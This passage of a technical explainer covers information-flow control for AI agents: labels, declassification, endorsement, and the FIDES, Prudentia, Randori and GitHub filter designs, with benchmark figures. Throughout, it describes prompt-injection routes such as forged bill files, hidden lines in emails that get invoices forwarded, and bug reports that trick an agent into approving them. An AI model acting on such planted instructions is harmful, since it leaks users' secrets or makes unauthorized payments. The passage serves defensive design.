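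Garby and colleagues had a similar problem with their agent, Randori, whose plan can specify in advance which data to trust. Attacks succeeded in 2 of its 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labelling the payment details with their source doesn't help if the genuine bill and the forged one would come from the same file.

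### False answers in the right form

APPA's check covers the form of an answer and not whether it is true. Suppose the form for the ticket allows numbers from 0 to 9,999, four severities and eight components. There are then

10,000 × 4 × 8 = 320,000

possible answers, or about 18 bits of information. A hostile page cannot send the main agent a sentence, but it may be able to choose any of those 320,000 answers. It could get a critical security flaw filed as trivial, or attach the report to the wrong ticket.

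Kravchenko and colleagues therefore treat trusting the answer as a separate decision. Values in this form stay untrusted unless whoever deploys the agent has declared the form trusted. Accepting an untrusted value lowers the main conversation's trust, and the tracker then blocks the ticket. LIO's toLabeled has no such exception, since its sealed result always keeps its label.

A designer can limit the damage by leaving dangerous answers out of the allowed options. In one of APPA's tests, the policy lets an email-sorting agent file messages only as "normal" or "spam". An attacker may get spam filed as "normal" but cannot get it marked "important".

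An answer in the required form can also leak a secret. A branch that had read a customer's four-digit PIN could return it as the ticket number, and the answer would pass the check. APPA therefore keeps the restrictions on who may read the answer unless its policy explicitly relaxes them.

### Leaks through the agent's decisions

An agent can also reveal a secret through its actions, for example by declining a meeting because it has read about a merger. Garby and colleagues object that FIDES, by design, does not track such implicit flows.

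*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* proves explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any given sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data does not change what those calls write to public places. It does not cover how the agent chose that sequence, a gap the paper acknowledges. The paper argues that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would in effect bar an agent from using any publicly visible tool after reading a secret.

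A single yes/no decision leaks little, but a series of them can reveal a whole secret. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL. Its interpreter tracks labels inside the program, but the loop that retries a failed program runs outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks them. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that adapts after each attempt could extract it one bit at a time. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this, but without a formal guarantee. Its interpreter also raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so it misses the leak in Fenton's program.

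Even toLabeled can leak a little, because the calling program can continue only if the sub-computation finishes. Code that loops forever when a secret has a certain value reveals something about that value. *Addressing Covert Termination and Timing Channels in Concurrent Information Flow Systems* (2012) describes this leak as limited in a program that does one thing at a time, but more dangerous when many parts run at once. An agent with many parallel branches would be closer to the dangerous case. LIO can reduce the risk with a clearance, a ceiling on the current label that stops code from reading the secret at all.

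Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that does track decisions. Anything a program computes because of a secret gets a secret label, and the program stops if a secret would determine whether it adds to a public conversation. They gave a computer-checked proof that every program that never endorses data, meaning it never raises a trust label, satisfies noninterference, apart from what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. Programs that do endorse data still protect secrets.

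Randori's results are some evidence that the stronger guarantee need not make agents useless. Randori, which is written in LLMbda, completed 54% of the banking tasks without endorsing any data, while CaMeL completed 37.5% using the same model with its policies on. But there were only 16 different tasks, and Randori enforced only some of CaMeL's policies. Randori's completion rate also rose to 65% when its plans were allowed to endorse data.

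## Lowering labels on purpose

Some work cannot go ahead until a label is lowered, even if the label is correct, which is why Randori completed more banking tasks when its plans could endorse data (mark it as trusted). A company may want to publish the average of its private salaries, or have an agent carry out the instructions in a customer's email. Better tracking would leave both labels in place, and hiding the data only postpones the problem. Someone has to decide that publishing the average or trusting the email is acceptable, and a good design limits what that decision covers.

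### Each owner relaxes their own restriction

In multilevel systems, a central authority chose the few programs that could downgrade data. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, gave that power to the people the data came from. A label in their decentralized label model is a list of policies, each with an owner and the readers whom that owner allows. The agent's draft in Microsoft's email example might have the label

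{Priya: Alex, Priya; Marco: Alex, Marco}

Someone may read the draft only if every owner allows it, so only Alex may. A join keeps all the policies from both inputs. Software acting for an owner can add readers to that owner's policy or remove the policy, but it cannot change another owner's policy.

If Priya decides that Marco may see her figures, she adds him to her list. Alex and Marco are then on both lists, and the reply can go out. A plain set of readers such as {Alex} would not support this, because it doesn't show which owner excluded Marco. Microsoft's prototype lets Alex approve the reply himself, but Myers and Liskov's stricter rule doesn't, because he owns neither policy.

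Their later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), gives an example in which neither side trusts the other with its data. Bob fills in his tax form with a program called WebTax, which also uses a private database belonging to its maker, Preparer.

Bob's tax data: {Bob: Bob}  
Preparer's database: {Preparer: Preparer}  
finished form: {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}

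At first nobody can read the form, because nobody is on both lists. WebTax has Preparer's authority, so it removes Preparer's policy and Bob can then read his form. It cannot remove Bob's policy, so it cannot send his data to anyone else, even if Bob has never inspected its code. Only the short routine that releases the form needs Preparer's authority. Running the rest of WebTax without it reduces the risk that a bug will release the database.

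The labels do not show whether a release is wise. Preparer has to judge whether a finished form reveals little about the database. In Myers and Liskov's example of a medical study, the researchers publish their results at the end. Publishing is safe only if the study has enough patients that nobody can work out one person's details, and the label check cannot establish that.

Trust labels work much the same way. An owner guarantees that only certain people or programs have affected a piece of data. To endorse the data, the owner adds a guarantee or removes a name from the list of possible influences. This affects other people only if they rely on that owner's guarantees.

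### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for releasing secrets by what may be released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. The decentralized label model mainly determines who controls the release. Multilevel systems restrict where it happens by requiring all downgrading to pass through trusted processes. A shop that sends a software key only after the customer has paid is following a rule about when to release a secret.

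A rule that settles only one of these questions can leave a gap. In one of Sabelfeld and Sands's examples, a system may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The rule doesn't specify who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and learn a 16-digit number in four purchases. Similarly, if a payroll system will release the average salary of any group, someone can ask about ten people, then about nine of them, and calculate the tenth person's salary.

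Sabelfeld and Sands also propose the principle that marking another release as intentional should never make a secure program insecure, since each mark loosens the requirements for being "secure". A programmer can therefore satisfy a checker by declaring every blocked flow intentional, much as the programmers of Civitas silenced warnings with empty exception handlers. A program that passes with 50 declared releases may have a much weaker guarantee than one that passes with two.

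### Releases that an attacker cannot steer

Even a release that the owner intended can be dangerous if an attacker can influence it. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who can change some of a program's inputs or code learns no more than one who only watches. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate this with a program like the following, where z is secret and y is public:

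if x then y := declassify(z)

The release is robust if only trusted code can set x and z. It is not robust if an attacker can set x, and so decide whether the secret is released, or can copy a different secret into z, and so decide which secret is released.

The same test works for an agent. Suppose Alex tells his agent to send Marco the sales figures, and the agent reads only Alex's request and a trusted file containing the figures. No outsider could have caused the release, so the release is robust. If the agent has also read a stranger's web page, the page might have caused it to send the figures or to choose a different file. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages follows this test by checking for new readers only when the context is untrusted. The prompt then names the people who would gain access.

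Robustness does not protect Alex from his own mistakes. If he names the wrong file, the release still passes, because no attacker influenced it.

The strict rule also blocks some legitimate business. When a company sells confidential reports, the customer, an outsider, chooses which report the company releases. Myers and colleagues let the program endorse that choice, so that the customer can affect the release only through it. They call this weaker guarantee qualified robustness.

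Endorsement also needs limits. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden's *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* describes a sealed-bid auction in which Bob's program receives Alice's bid in a form he cannot read. The program adds 1 to the bid without opening it and submits the result as Bob's. If the auctioneer endorses that bid, Bob always wins at the lowest possible price. The remedy is to refuse to endorse anything that its supplier could not have read. If Alice's bid is labelled secret from Bob, his altered copy inherits that label and the auctioneer rejects it.

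### One endorsement or ten approvals

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues published in February 2026, lets an agent choose which kind of decision to ask for. It is built on FIDES, so untrusted text stays hidden in variables until the agent opens them. FIDES leaves its agent unaware of the security policies, whereas Prudentia gives the agent the policy for each tool and the current context label. Before opening a variable, the agent is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. It then has two options:

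- It can ask the user to endorse the data. If the user agrees, the context stays trusted and later actions need no approval on that account.
- It can open the data without endorsement. The context becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve each later action that requires a trusted context.

Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires such an action. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user only wants a summary, endorsement is unnecessary, because the agent can show one from an untrusted context. In one test, the user asked for descriptions of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia opened the calendar entries and the email with the link without endorsement, and finished without asking the user anything.

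Kolluri and colleagues introduced two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Let v be the number of actions in a task that fail the policy check and so need a person's decision. Then

intervention load = the sum of v over all completed tasks  
completion at k = tasks completed with v ≤ k / all tasks attempted

Suppose an agent completes three tasks with 0, 1 and 3 interventions and fails a fourth after 6. Its load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, because the failed task does not count. Its completion rate is 25% with no interventions, 50% with at most one and 75% with at most three. An agent can lower its load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals, so the load means little without the completion rate.

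The table compares the two designs on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs. "Total completed" places no limit on interventions.

| Model | Load: FIDES | Load: Prudentia | Completed with none: FIDES | Completed with none: Prudentia | Total completed: FIDES | Total completed: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
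| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

On AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, Prudentia with o4-mini needed about half as many interventions as FIDES, or roughly one for every four completed tasks compared with one for every two. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. With o3-mini, the two systems needed similar numbers of interventions, and Prudentia's main gain was that it completed more tasks without any intervention.

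GPT-5 benefited most, while GPT-4o did worse on both measures of autonomy. FIDES's low load with GPT-4o comes partly from its low completion rate, but FIDES also completed more tasks without any interventions. Kolluri and colleagues report that reasoning models cope better with the extra complexity of variables and policies. Prudentia's long instructions and planning steps also make it more expensive. With GPT-4o, its average cost per task was about two to two and a half times that of FIDES.

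Even without better planning, a cautious propagation rule can interrupt people less than a rule that ignores where data came from. With o4-mini, an ordinary agent that asked about every consequential action had an intervention load of 48.6. Adding labels and asking only when an action broke the policy cut the load to 34.6, with the same tasks completed.

Prudentia also had a load of zero on WASP, a set of tests for web-browsing agents, and blocked every attack. The user tasks were only to comment on or upvote a post, so the agent never had to open untrusted text to choose its next step. FIDES would do about as well on these tasks.

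### What one endorsement can let through

No people made decisions in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the actions needed to complete a task and stop any action caused by an attack. The experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands gives good reason to doubt the second assumption. People may judge better when they have fewer decisions to make, but Prudentia's evaluation did not measure that.

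A mistaken endorsement can also do more damage than mistakenly approving a single action. Suppose the email with ten to-do items has an eleventh line telling the agent to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. If the user endorses the email without noticing that line, the agent can forward the invoices without asking again. With separate approvals, the user would at least have seen a prompt for that action. The agent's plan lists the actions it expects to take, but the policy does not restrict the agent to them. A narrower endorsement could cover only the listed actions and require approval for anything else.

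Prudentia has no equivalent option for secrets. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declassify a piece of data once for the rest of a task, but left this out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Alex may be happy for Marco to have the sales figures but not for the agent to put them in a message to a customer. Approving each message lets him consider its recipient and wording. This seems the right default, because he can't take a secret back once a stranger has read it.

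### Exceptions in GitHub's integrity filter

The integrity filter in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which keeps material below a minimum trust level away from the agent, already allows planned exceptions. GitHub defines five levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that have become part of the main code |
| Approved | Content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories |
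| Unapproved | Content from other people who have contributed code |
| None | Content from people with no history in the repository |
| Blocked | Content from users on a block list |

A maintainer (someone who runs the repository) sets the minimum for each workflow. Public repositories default to "approved". Private ones have no default minimum, and setting it to "approved" would change little because everything in them already has that level. A customer's email pasted into a private issue would therefore get through.

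A single minimum would often exclude something useful, such as a good bug report from a stranger. Lowering it to admit that report would also admit every other stranger's reports. GitHub Next describes "escape hatches" that change the level of particular people or items instead. The software applies them in this order:

1. The author's relationship to the repository sets the starting level.
2. If the author is on a list of trusted users or bots, the level rises to "approved".
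3. If the item has an approval label, the level rises to "approved". (These are GitHub's ordinary tags for issues, such as "triaged", and not security labels.)
4. If a qualified maintainer has added an endorsing emoji, by default a thumbs-up or a heart, the level rises to "approved".
5. If a qualified maintainer has added a disapproving emoji, the level falls to "none" by default, whatever happened in steps 2 to 4.
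6. If the author is on the block list, the filter always removes the item.

Suppose a stranger reports a bug. The report starts at "none", and a maintainer tags it "triaged", which raises it to "approved". A second maintainer notices a suspicious instruction in the text and adds a thumbs-down. The report drops back to "none", so an agent with a minimum of "approved" cannot read it. One objection overrides any number of endorsements, which is sensible when a mistake could give an attacker control of an agent. GitHub also offers refusal labels, which override approval labels and the list of trusted users.

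The emoji option is convenient, and maintainers have to turn it on. But people already use a thumbs-up to mean "I have this bug too". Once the option is on, a maintainer who gives a thumbs-up for that reason also endorses the report for agents, perhaps without having read all of it.

Approval tags can fail the robustness test. If an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports can also add the "triaged" tag, an instruction hidden in a report could make the agent approve it. A second agent with a stricter minimum would then read the report. Maintainers can prevent this by using a tag that only people can add. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter would also treat an attacker's comments from a stolen maintainer account as approved.

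The filter logs each item it removes, along with the author, the tool that fetched it and the reason. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) counted 1,543 removals in 52 workflow runs during one week in March. The tool for listing issues accounted for 73% of them, and 95% happened on a single day. This concentration suggests that a maintainer should check one or two workflows before lowering the minimum everywhere. The log covers only removed items, so to find a bad exception, a maintainer would also need a record of what the exceptions let through.

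### When an exception becomes the next workaround

A planned exception acts as a workaround when it admits cases nobody has considered. If a maintainer reads a bug report and approves it, the approval covers only that report. Adding its author to the trusted list also approves everything the author writes in future, much like allowing every Python command because one test was harmless.

| Exception | What it covers | When it ends |
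|---|---|---|
| Approving one action in Prudentia | That action | After one use |
| Endorsing an email in Prudentia | Anything the agent does because of the email | At the end of the task |
| Approval tag on GitHub | One issue or proposed change | When someone removes the tag |
| Trusted user on GitHub | Everything that person writes | When someone removes the name |

Single-use exceptions, such as APPA's permission for one blocked call, leave an attacker nothing to exploit later. But each new case needs another decision, and people who receive too many requests may go back to approving them without reading. A standing exception is therefore sometimes better for frequent, low-risk work.

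Narrowing an exception reduces the harm it can do without adding prompts for the work it was meant to allow. A maintainer can approve one report instead of trusting its author, and a company can let only one short routine release data, as in WebTax. GitHub lets an organisation share lists of trusted users and approval labels across workflows. This saves work, but a name added for one team then becomes an exception in every workflow that uses the list.

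Expiry dates limit how many exceptions accumulate. If a team adds exceptions at a steady rate and each lasts a fixed time, then

active exceptions = exceptions added per week × weeks each one lasts

A team that adds two exceptions a week and never removes any will have 104 after a year. If each expires after four weeks, it will have about eight, plus any that someone renews. Expiry dates achieve little if people renew everything automatically. GitHub lists no expiry date or single-use option among its filter's settings, so maintainers have to remove old names and tags themselves. An expiry date would help with a contractor who has left, or with a tag on an issue whose author might later edit the text.

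An audit can find exceptions that nobody uses or that let through far more than anyone intended. It should record who granted each exception, why, and what has passed through it since. As with approval prompts, the approval rate alone is weak evidence of careful review. A team could occasionally submit a harmless test item containing an obvious planted instruction and check whether anyone refuses to endorse it.

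Audits come too late to stop a secret from leaking or an agent from making a payment. Exceptions for irreversible actions like these therefore need to be narrow and single-use. If the worst outcome is a misfiled bug report that someone can correct, a standing exception with an expiry date and regular reviews is probably enough.
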